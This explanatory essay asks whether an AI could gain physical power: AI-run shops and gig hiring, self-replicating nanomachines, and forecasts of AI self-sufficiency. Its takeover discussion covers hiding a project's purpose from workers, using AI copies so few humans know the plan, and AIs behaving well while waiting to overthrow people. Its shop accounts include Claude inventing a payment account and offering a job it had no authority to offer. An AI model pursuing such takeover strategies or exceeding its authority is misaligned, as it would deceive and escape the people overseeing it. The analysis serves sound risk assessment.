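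An AI with money can hire people to do physical tasks. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can do this, opened on 1 February 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job. The jobs in Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* include counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton for $100 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

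By mid-February more than 518,000 people had signed up, according to a WIRED figure in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, while the site had just over 11,000 job ads, or about one for every 47 people. By July the platform's own count was above 776,000. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the tasks were still small, such as checking that a shop's address exists.

Signing up for RentAHuman is free, and a job advertised there may never be completed. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed more than 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job collecting a parcel had attracted 30 applicants, but nobody had completed it. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) tried to find work there and earned nothing. Still, plenty of people seem willing to work for a machine if it pays. The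 site has lacked agents with money and something useful for people to do. A company or a developer is usually behind the agents it does have, so the money mostly belongs to people.

### Shops with an AI in charge

Running a business is a harder test than ordering beer, because the AI has to earn what it spends and keep people working for months. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, has run several such trials. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's reasons, it runs them to learn when AI will be able to acquire resources by itself. One of its worries is that a misaligned AI could earn money and spend it on some other goal, which is close to the start of the paperclip story.

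*Project Vend* describes the first real shop, a small refrigerator with some baskets on top in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic had its model Claude run it for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, and people from Andon Labs filled the shelves for an hourly fee.

Claude lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if nearly all the customers were staff, it said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also once claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red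 tie. Anthropic thought better tools and models could fix most of these failures.

By December 2025, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* post (2025), newer models with better tools had largely ended the loss-making weeks at the vending business Claude ran, which had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claude must look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But people could still talk it into bad ideas. Although it had no authority to hire anyone, it offered a member of staff a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the AI that served as its chief executive, it took one employee's word for how a whole group had voted and announced that a human had won the job. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded it to give away its entire stock.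 An AI trying to build up resources would have to deal with people working much harder to cheat it.

In April 2026 Andon Labs tested an AI agent called Luna in a full-sized shop. The company rented premises in San Francisco for three years and asked Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a credit card and a connection to the internet. Luna picked the stock and the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). It watches the shop through security cameras and works by email and phone. It found its two employees by advertising on a jobs website and interviewing applicants with its camera off. Moneywise reports that one of them told a newspaper he had been wary of AI scams, but he took the job.

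In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI had fired a person. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna had written a policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would bring a formal warning, but then lost track of it and kept excusing the employee. It acted only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory and consider whether the employee was right for the job. People at the company then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

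The shop has not made a profit. A reporter for the local news site SFGate visited in September, found no other customers and learned that the $100,000 was down to $60,000, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A café in Stockholm, managed by an AI called Mona, had a busier start. Mona hired two baristas, and the café took more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days, including $952 from a customer who wanted to give away 300 coffees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But by early May less than $5,000 of the café's original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Some of the money went on 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Willison (2026) lists this among several odd purchases in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

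*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, as saying that AI does better when the operation is simpler. An agent that took orders from about 25 journalists at once lost track of several and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. Even so, Petersson guessed that AI could be running something like Walmart in about two years. He has a commercial interest in this being true, but in less than a year AI went from running an office fridge that lost money to running one that mostly did not.

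These trials cover hiring, scheduling, buying and selling on a small scale, with work that most adults can learn quickly. None involved building a factory, running a mine or keeping a team of specialists together on a difficult engineering project. Andon Labs also supplied much of what an AI acting against its makers' wishes would have to find elsewhere. It signed the lease and formally employs the staff on guaranteed pay, and its people still approve significant purchases.

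### What wages can buy

Lee doubted that an AI could inspire much loyalty, but the work at Luna's shop gets done without much of it. One of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum* that Luna is a "decent manager", but that he sometimes ignores its instructions, for instance when it tells him to check something in the back and he would rather stay on the shop floor. Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said. An AI that depends on employees like him benefits from their common sense when its orders are foolish, but that same common sense would get in its way if the orders were harmful.

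Building an industrial base that could eventually run without people would take far more workers, for years. An AI could get much of this work done by paying wages. If it took 100,000 people at $50,000 a year for ten years, the wage bill would be $50 billion. The largest technology companies each spend more than that on buildings and equipment in a single year. Most of the workers could know as little about the purpose of their work as those at Oak Ridge did. The AI would still have to get the money, and the results from the shops suggest that it could not earn this much by running shops. It might do better at remote work such as programming, which AI already does well.

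Loyalty matters more among the people who know what the project is really for. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance each year of giving it away, independently of the others. With *n* such people, the chance that the secret lasts *t* years is

0.99^(*n* × *t*)

Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of leaking the secret in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that five people all keep it for ten years is about 60%. For fifty people it is less than 1%. The assumed leak rate is made up, and real leaks are not independent, but the number of insiders would matter a great deal at any plausible rate. Human conspirators need insiders to do the planning, the accounts and the management. An AI could give those jobs to copies of itself, so it might need very few people who knew the truth, and perhaps none. Lee's argument is weaker against that kind of organisation than against one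 where every important post needs a human accomplice.

Copies of an AI could do little once people discovered its plan. Paid workers can walk out, and most would if they learned that the factory they were building was meant to replace everyone permanently. The government could also seize the site or cut off its power. The AI would then need people willing to defend it, or machines that could, and none of the evidence from errands and shops suggests that it could hire such people. A large industrial site is also hard to hide, although officials who inspected it might see only an ordinary factory.

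An AI may not need to hide anything if people build the industry for their own reasons, which is what Karnofsky expects by default. He expects companies to use huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and to put some of them in charge of robots and weapons. If those AIs wanted to overthrow people, they would mostly behave well and wait for a good opportunity. No worker would have to be loyal to an AI, since everyone would work for a normal employer. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a system that lets anyone hand a business over to AI agents with access to its email, phone and bank account. Handing over a steel industry is very different from handing over a café, but the owners of a steel company would face the same temptation if AI managers became good enough. How quickly industry could grow under such managers, with people still doing the manual work, is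 a separate question.

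## Could an AI design self-copying molecular machines without years of experiments?

An AI that built up an industry by hiring people would need a great many of them for years. Some proponents think it could do without most of them by designing bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves from surrounding materials, and getting an existing laboratory to make the first one. If it could get the design right without experiments, it would need human help for perhaps a few weeks and would not need robots, mines or factories. This reply to the embodiment objection would therefore remove more obstacles than any other.

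Lee reports in Understanding AI that Bostrom's brief account of a takeover in *Superintelligence* sketched two ways for an AI to win. One was self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology that would spread across the world before people knew what was happening. The other was an engineered disease, which might kill people but would not give the AI any machines.

Yudkowsky described a fuller version in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which *Contra EY*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes at length. In it, an AI orders custom-made molecules online and persuades someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. The molecules form a crude factory, which builds tougher machines. These machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements in the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky called this plan a lower bound, since a superintelligence would presumably think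 of something better. This makes his argument hard to refute, because a flaw in this plan does not show that every other plan has one. But the plan is a lower bound only if it would work, which depends on whether such machines are possible and whether anyone could design them without a long series of failures.

### What an assembler would have to do

Drexler, whose 1986 book Bostrom had cited for molecular manufacturing, used "assembler" to mean a device that "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". The definition appears in *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a page from the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. In ordinary chemistry, huge numbers of molecules collide at random until most have reacted. An assembler would bring one reactive molecule to a chosen spot, hold it there until it bonded, let go and fetch the next. It would also need a supply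 of the right molecules, energy, a way to shed heat and instructions. To copy itself, it would have to build every one of its own parts this way.

Robert Freitas, a theorist of such machines, estimated in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that a two-armed assembler might contain about 16 million atoms. That would make it nearly fifty times as heavy as a ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, but only about as big as a medium-sized virus. It would get its power and instructions from outside, so it could not run on its own in the wild.

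Drexler expects assemblers to carry out roughly a million steps a second. If each step added one atom, Freitas's device would take 16 seconds to assemble as many atoms as it contains. This is why proponents expect such machines to multiply so fast, though limited supplies of energy and raw material would slow them down.

Accuracy is a harder problem than speed. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of completing *N* steps without a mistake is

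(1 − ε)^*N*

With 16 million steps, the device has an even chance of making a perfect copy only if ε is about one in 23 million. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's official review of American nanotechnology, likewise says that when molecules assemble by themselves, the chance of a critical error grows with the number of parts, until hardly any of the products work. Living cells check and repair what they make, so a cell copying its DNA gets only about one letter in a billion wrong. An assembler would need its own system of checks, or a design that tolerated mistakes, and either would make it more complicated.

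Drexler and others later preferred a desktop factory to microscopic roaming machines. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* proposes a machine that runs on electricity and a simple fuel such as propane or natural gas, and needs cooling. This design seems more practical, but it would be less useful to an AI trying to act quickly, because it depends on gas and electricity supplies that people could disconnect.

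### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001 why he thought no one could build an assembler. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that controlling a chemical reaction means controlling all the atoms close to it, and that many manipulators would not fit because they are made of atoms too. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would bond to the manipulator holding it and would not come off at the right moment.

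Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents with three further letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without anything holding them in place. Ribosomes already build proteins without fingers. This was a good answer, although Drexler had perhaps invited the misreading by defining an assembler as something that could bond atoms in almost any pattern.

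Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction, could do precise chemistry. But enzymes only work in water, he wrote, and so cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that he meant a miniature dry factory, with conveyors and computers. He argued that holding the molecules in the right positions would by itself prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably.

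Smalley overstated his case about water, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. He also wrongly treated Drexler's lack of a working plan as an admission that the idea could not work. But his point about the short list of reactions was serious, and neither man could settle it by letter because it needed experiments, and very few had been done.

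If he is right about materials, a self-copying machine that worked like a living cell might displace people, but it could not make a steel paperclip. It might be able to make Yudkowsky's molecular squiggles.

Three years later, the National Research Council's committee reached no firmer conclusion. Lee quotes its finding that the feasibility of Drexler's approach "cannot be reliably predicted". According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee knew of no experiments that could support a prediction, and it recommended doing some. It saw no fundamental barrier to shaping surfaces one atom at a time, and an Australian group had already put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The committee estimated that industry would reach the scale of atoms in about forty years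 if the smallest features on chips kept halving about every five years. But that work uses very large machines to carve flat surfaces, and it would not address the problem of self-copying.

### Ten months on a diamond surface

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by the theorists Freitas and Ralph Merkle, did try to build an assembler. It started in the early 2000s and hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. The forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, looked into what became of it in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). The title comes from Yudkowsky's name for the machines in his scenario. "Diamondoid" refers to strong, cage-like carbon molecules that resemble fragments of diamond.

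The first task was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. At this scale, a tool has to bond to its load and then break the bond to release it, which titotal compares to laying bricks with a hand glued to each one. In the group's calculations, lowering the tool was easy because the energy of the system fell by about 3 electronvolts once the carbon touched the surface. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and the carbon tended to come away with it. A tool with germanium atoms at its tip left the carbon behind in only one simulation out of five, and a silicon version never did. A later paper claimed that better simulations showed the germanium tool working every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

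Two of these tools would also fuse if their tips touched. These problems look a lot like Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. But they concern one kind of tool, and Drexler had said that chemists would have to choose different reactants or conditions when a reaction went wrong.

The group's one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, didn't get far enough to test any of this. Ten months of work on diamond produced a few blurred images. Diamond surfaces are hard to prepare, and whenever the microscope's tip lost its shape, the team had to move it to a metal sample to restore it. Without a clear image, nobody could tell whether a pair of carbon atoms had landed in the right place. The team then turned to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch. By then the theorists had published about a dozen papers, all about later stages of the process than the one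 where the experiments had failed.

One underfunded project is weak evidence about what a determined effort could achieve. Still, Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such a microscope to build even a simple three-dimensional structure, 33 years after researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. titotal guessed that at the current rate nanofactories would take at least another 60 years, if they ever arrived. Enthusiasts have been far too hopeful before, as when Yudkowsky predicted in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 at the latest. More recent evidence is scarce, but in the undated blog post *Mechanosynthesis Without Carbon Dimer Pick and Place*, Kakama is still looking for tools that might make placing carbon this way practical.

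Chemists have had more success with softer machines that work in liquid. One team made a molecular arm, driven by changes in the surrounding solution, that picks up a cargo molecule and puts it down somewhere else. Others have folded DNA into boxes and flasks. Drexler suggested using machines like these to build stiffer ones, and Yudkowsky's scenario takes much the same route, starting with a crude first factory. titotal doubts that a wobbly biological machine would hold a tool more steadily than a computer-controlled microscope, and does not see how the machine would stop two tools from sticking together.

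### How far calculation can replace experiment

An AI might try to find such problems by simulation. *Contra EY* points out that this assumes a computer can simulate the physical system at all, and that it can do so in a reasonable time. The second assumption is much more doubtful. Quantum mechanics governs how atoms bond, but exact solutions become impractically slow to compute as the number of electrons rises, so chemists use approximations. In the most common one, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. Going from a thousand atoms to the 16 million in Freitas's assembler would multiply the work by 16,000³, or about four trillion.

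A sensible designer could reserve careful calculation for the few dozen atoms that take part in a reaction and treat the rest as ordinary solid parts. But approximations are least reliable where bonds form and break, and an assembler works by forming and breaking bonds.

Yudkowsky's best example on the other side is AlphaFold. Critics used to ask him how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without computers the size of a planet, and then a fairly ordinary AI system did it. AlphaFold learned from laboratory data instead of solving the quantum equations, so there can be a shortcut where exact calculation is infeasible, provided the data exist. *Contra EY* objected in 2022 that AlphaFold could not handle groups of proteins or other molecules attached to them, but later versions can. Data on proteins are plentiful, but there are almost no data on carbon on diamond, so an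 AI would first have to get somebody to collect them.

*Contra EY* also argues from history that an AI would need 30 years or more. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but it drew on decades of earlier work on aircraft. The first mass-produced aeroplane came 27 years after the Wright brothers began, and messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years from first synthesis to mass production. These intervals are a poor guide to how many experiments an inventor needs, because they include years when hardly anyone had the money or the interest. They also depend on the starting point chosen. *Contra EY* counts forty years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered fission only in December 1938 and tested a bomb less than seven years later.

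### One design in nine

Researchers have now measured how often an AI's molecular designs work when somebody makes them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported on small proteins designed to bind to five chosen targets. GPT-6.2 designed their shapes by reasoning and writing code, while specialised models supplied the sequences and picked the candidates. A partner company tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same report says that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design, gave a rate of 19%, though for a different set of targets. Results varied widely between targets, with one accounting for 18 of the 35 successes and another for just one, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*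 (2026).

The models did much better when they started from something that already worked. When they redesigned the binding parts of known antibody fragments, 70% of 182 new versions still bound, as did 66% of 272 in a second set.

A machine is much more complex than a single binding protein. If a device needs *n* newly designed parts, and each works independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them work at the first attempt is *p*^*n*. A bacterial ribosome has about 55 different proteins, so the last column below gives a rough idea of what a machine of that complexity would require.

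| Chance that one part works | 2 parts | 10 parts | 55 parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.9% | 1.2% | 1 in 4 billion | effectively zero |
| 70% | 49% | 2.8% | 1 in 330 million |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 58% |

A designer would need to get each of 55 parts right nearly 99% of the time to have an even chance of getting them all right. Today's models are not that reliable, and Yudkowsky's scenario, which relies on a single order of molecules, looks very optimistic even for a much better designer.

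The odds are much better if the AI can test the parts separately. At a success rate of 10.9%, forty different designs for a part give a 99% chance that at least one works. An AI could order forty versions of each of 55 parts, 2,200 designs in all, and have a better than even chance of a working version of every part after one round of tests. That is only about seven times as many designs as OpenAI's partner tested. A few large experiments would therefore remove most of the difficulty that the 10.9% success rate poses for a plan with no experiments.

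These calculations overstate the AI's chances in some ways. Binding is only a first step, and oaoage lists specificity, stability and biological activity among the properties researchers would still have to test. A part of an assembler would have to grip the right molecule and then release it. The parts would also have to work together, and 55 parts form 1,485 pairs, in any of which the two parts might interfere with each other. On the other hand, success rates have risen fast and may well keep rising. A few years ago, designers often had to screen thousands of candidates to find a handful that bound.

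The testing is getting faster too. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 planned experiments, laboratory robots at Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds, the project tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein without living cells and cut the cost by 40%. Once GPT-5 had a computer and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to beat the previous best, or about twenty days a round. At that pace, forty consecutive rounds would take a little over two years. Kelly is still right that experiments take time, but they take less than he might have expected.

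This partly outdates titotal's 2023 claim that an AI would have to work at the pace of human laboratory staff or spend years getting an automated laboratory built. At least one such laboratory now takes its instructions over the internet. However, it mixes liquids and cannot place individual atoms, and people still had to handle ingredients and improve procedures. GPT-5 was also adjusting a well-understood process for one protein, a far smaller job than inventing a new kind of machine. Even then, mixtures often made less protein in the robots' small wells than in test tubes, partly because less oxygen reached them. OpenAI concluded that biology "still requires testing and iteration". OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* contrasts biology with mathematics and theoretical physics, where researchers can check ideas without an experiment and where AI's progress has been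 easiest to see.

### What bacteria prove

Proponents' best evidence is the existence of bacteria, which nobody disputes. Some bacteria copy themselves using only sunlight, air, water and a few minerals, so the laws of physics must allow self-copying machines on this scale. titotal agrees, and puts the chance that something self-copying and more impressive than a bacterium is possible at over 95%.

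But bacteria are the product of billions of years of trial and error, in which nearly every change that had an effect was harmful. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States announced a living cell with only 473 genes, which they had made by cutting down the genome of an existing bacterium. Their first design, based on what biologists then knew, did not produce a living cell. They needed three cycles of design and testing, even though they were only removing parts from a cell that already worked, and at the end they still did not know what 149 of the genes did. But three cycles is not very many, and a better designer might have needed fewer.

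Bacteria are also weak evidence about whether dry, rigid machines are possible. Yudkowsky replied to titotal that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" instead of "diamondoid", because people had fixated on the lack of any known way to build diamond. Covalent bonds are the strong bonds within molecules, whereas proteins keep their folded shape mostly through weaker forces. A machine with strong bonds throughout could be much tougher than a bacterium, even if it contained no diamond. This claim is broader, so it is more likely to be true of some machine, but critics have no specific design to check.

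Another commenter, Muireall, described the consequences of giving up diamond's stiffness. Molecules would drift into place instead of arriving on a conveyor, steps would sometimes fail, and the machine would need ways to repair itself and recycle its parts, much as a cell does. The more closely a design resembles a bacterium, the better the evidence that it could exist. But there is also less reason to expect it to take the planet apart, since bacteria have not done so in billions of years.

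### A million superintelligences and a few years

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, replied to titotal that the record of human research is the wrong standard of comparison. He asked whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he thought, they would probably have better ways of taking over. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance of some kind of extremely powerful nanofactory, and about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. He admitted that he had made the numbers up, and suspected that titotal had done the same.

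titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed most about experiments, which titotal expected to be the bottleneck for an AI working in secret. Kokotajlo said he had not assumed secrecy. He thought a million superintelligences served by an obedient nation might build a specialised automated laboratory in less than a year, or in a couple of years. titotal answered that somebody in that nation would surely reveal the plan, and that an AI able to control so many minds would hardly need nanotechnology.

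Kokotajlo's story differs from Yudkowsky's, in which molecular machines are how an AI with almost no physical power quickly gets a great deal of it. Kokotajlo's AIs already have a country's laboratories and workers at their disposal. They might well go on to invent extraordinary machines, but they would have acquired most of what the embodiment objection says they lack before the first one worked.

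## How many people does an AI need to keep running?

An AI that can use a nation's laboratories and workers still depends on them. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra asked when AIs would be self-sufficient, meaning that they could keep multiplying even if a plague killed every human. She thinks AIs might reach that point within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

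Cotra chose this milestone partly because people disagree about what "artificial general intelligence" means, and partly because AIs that had not reached it could not survive for long without humans.

### What the AIs would have to take over

Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to maintain their power supply and the buildings that house their chips, and to replace worn-out parts. Making more copies might be easy at first, because they could rewrite their own software to run on fewer chips. After that, they would need more hardware. Cotra writes that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips, and build data centres and new sources of power. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as solar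 storms. She expects this to require science well beyond what people know today.

Each item on the list depends on many others that are not on it. Chipmakers, for example, melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, and most of that quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, and its mines stopped work for a couple of weeks. Chip plants had stocks and kept running, but getting the quartz moving again took electricians, road crews and railway workers. Workers like these probably don't think of themselves as part of the chip industry, but any count of the people an AI needs has to include them.

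Cotra's test also depends on what people have installed. An AI might know how to run a power station and still fail the test, because people were doing the work until they died and the site had no robots. She doesn't see this as a flaw in the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

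Other writers expect a longer delay. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post, notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and suggests ten years as a naive guess for AI. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a magazine interview, Arvind Narayanan told Cotra that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits the pace. Cotra's estimate of a couple of years is believable for AI companies and chip designers, but less so for mines, railways and electricity companies, which often keep equipment in service for decades and must satisfy regulators.

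### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

There is a lot of ground between an AI that helps people and one that can do without them. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, divides it up by asking how much output a sector would lose if nobody could work in it. Call that share *h*, and call the share it would lose without its AIs *a*. Her three milestones are then:

- **Adequacy** (*h* < 1). Machines on their own can produce something, however little.
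- **Parity** (*h* < *a*). Losing the people would do less damage than losing the AIs.
- **Supremacy** (*h* < 0). Output would go up if the people left.

In every major sector, *h* has always been 1. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but if nobody could farm, the tractors would sit idle. Chess, however, has reached supremacy, because a human partner now only slows a chess program down.

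She applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chip plants, their suppliers, the power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. Adequacy in production is roughly the same as self-sufficiency. Parity cannot come before adequacy, because *a* cannot be more than 1, so *h* must already be below 1 when parity arrives.

She wrote in Planned Obsolescence in April 2026 that she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might have passed it. She expected parity in research a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her median dates for parity as early 2030 in research and mid-2032 in production. Its own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, though its version of the production milestone also includes the ability to win wars. It points out that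 the gap between two medians overstates the likely wait, because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time and those chances add up.

Cotra's dates are not perfectly consistent. If production has an even chance of reaching parity by mid-2032, it should have at least an even chance of reaching adequacy by then, but she has given self-sufficiency an even chance within ten years, which is later. She may consider self-sufficiency slightly harder than adequacy because it has to last indefinitely. Forecasters also normally shift dates like these by a few years when they reconsider them.

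The research half of the scale has since moved faster than she expected. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that AI capabilities there had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect that by some point in 2027 a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have only the world's best human researchers. This milestone is close to Cotra's research parity, and the forecast date is about three years earlier than her April median.

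METR's investigation was about research, so it does not show that AI is any closer to running a mine. Cotra's analysis also suggests that physical inputs matter a lot. She estimates that AI may be speeding up the work of Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, yet overall progress has only doubled, partly because it depends so much on computing power for experiments and training.

She expects the two halves to connect because automated research would produce AIs that learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and make chips. She thinks self-sufficiency would then mainly require people to install AI in enough places and build enough actuators for it to use. Lee thinks this last stage will take decades.

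### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated with Clara Collier of *Asterisk* when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra held to an even chance within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Some forecasters are in between. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

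Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical side. His evidence comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the interview, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch to people at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, though he suspects thin profits, the cost of human maintenance and the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable.

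Starship may be a poor guide to automating a chip plant, because a robot that could run one would be worth far more than a robot that delivers lunch. Lee's other example, the driverless taxi company Waymo, is harder to dismiss. Replacing taxi drivers would be lucrative and Waymo's technology basically works, but he still expects the company to need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. For humanoid robots, he allows another 10 to 20 years to get from the first prototype that can do what a person can to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

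Cotra asked Lee whether, if robot bodies were as good as human ones and production doubled every year, everyone should just extrapolate that trend until there were enough robots. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall quite predictably as output grows, but he was less willing to extrapolate reliability. Ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations, and it proved very hard to predict when it would handle 99.99%.

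Part of Cotra's forecast depends on tiny self-copying machines instead of robots, and she does not think anyone can give that route a very low probability. Lee expects a clever enough AI to work something out eventually, but thinks it could take decades.

### What the technicians know

Lee doubts that the AIs would know enough to run the machines even if they had bodies. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of what the workers know is tacit knowledge they have never written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings on a particular machine prevent a particular fault.

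Chip companies behave as if he is right about this. Under Intel's long-standing Copy Exactly! policy, engineers reproduce a successful production line as closely as possible in each new plant because they cannot be sure which details matter.

Cotra gave two answers. One is that companies will already have trained AIs on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese technician's work is profitable. The other is that AIs may become good enough learners to manage without it. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

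Lee wasn't sure how profitable it would be to replace the staff of a chip plant. It would save some wages, but he assumed that the plants had already automated most of the routine work and kept people mainly to fix things, so it might not make the plant run much faster. Collier and Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than they can get from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, and the United States lacks trained people to staff new plants. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but suspected that the real shortage was of expertise that is hard to write down. He may well be right, but such a shortage would give companies a strong reason to get that expertise into machines.

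In 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first advanced plant in Arizona from 2024 to 2025, blamed a shortage of skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. By late 2024, the plant's early production had about as high a share of working chips as similar plants in Taiwan. The knowledge therefore took a year or two to transfer, rather than Lee's decades, but experienced people had to bring it. An AI could also learn from such people, for instance by watching them through cameras and reading a log of every repair, but only while they were still around.

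Without people, an AI would be slow to learn chipmaking. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so an AI that learned only from finished chips would get about four rounds of experiments a year. It could learn faster by measuring chips during production and trying many settings in parallel. Kelly's argument about experiments also applies here, except that the AI would know that a working process exists.

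### The last one per cent

Lee's other main argument is that the AIs would need people in many different places. Robots might do 99% of the work in many jobs, but somebody would have to be there for the rest. He mentions miners, loggers, and people who climb telephone poles to replace cables or crawl under buildings to connect them. If the AIs need something from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine. He expects that for a long time the cheapest arrangement will be a simple, specialised robot with a human helper who brings it parts and repairs it when it breaks.

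Companies already run many hydroelectric power stations by remote control with nobody on site, and a large gas-fired station may have only a few dozen employees. A nuclear station has several hundred, and it brings in hundreds more contractors when it shuts down to refuel every 18 months to two years, so the number of people there on an ordinary day is lower than the number it needs to keep running.

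The last 1% of the work could require more than 1% of the people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 million people keep today's AIs running and robots take over 99% of their work. The remaining work would occupy 200,000 people if it were all in one place. But if it is spread over 100,000 sites that each need someone present day and night, it would take about 500,000 people, because covering each post takes about five. Halving the remaining work would not reduce that number, because every site would still need someone. The number would fall only if robots could do everything at some sites, or if the AIs closed sites they didn't need. The AIs could probably close many, since much of the economy makes things that only people want.

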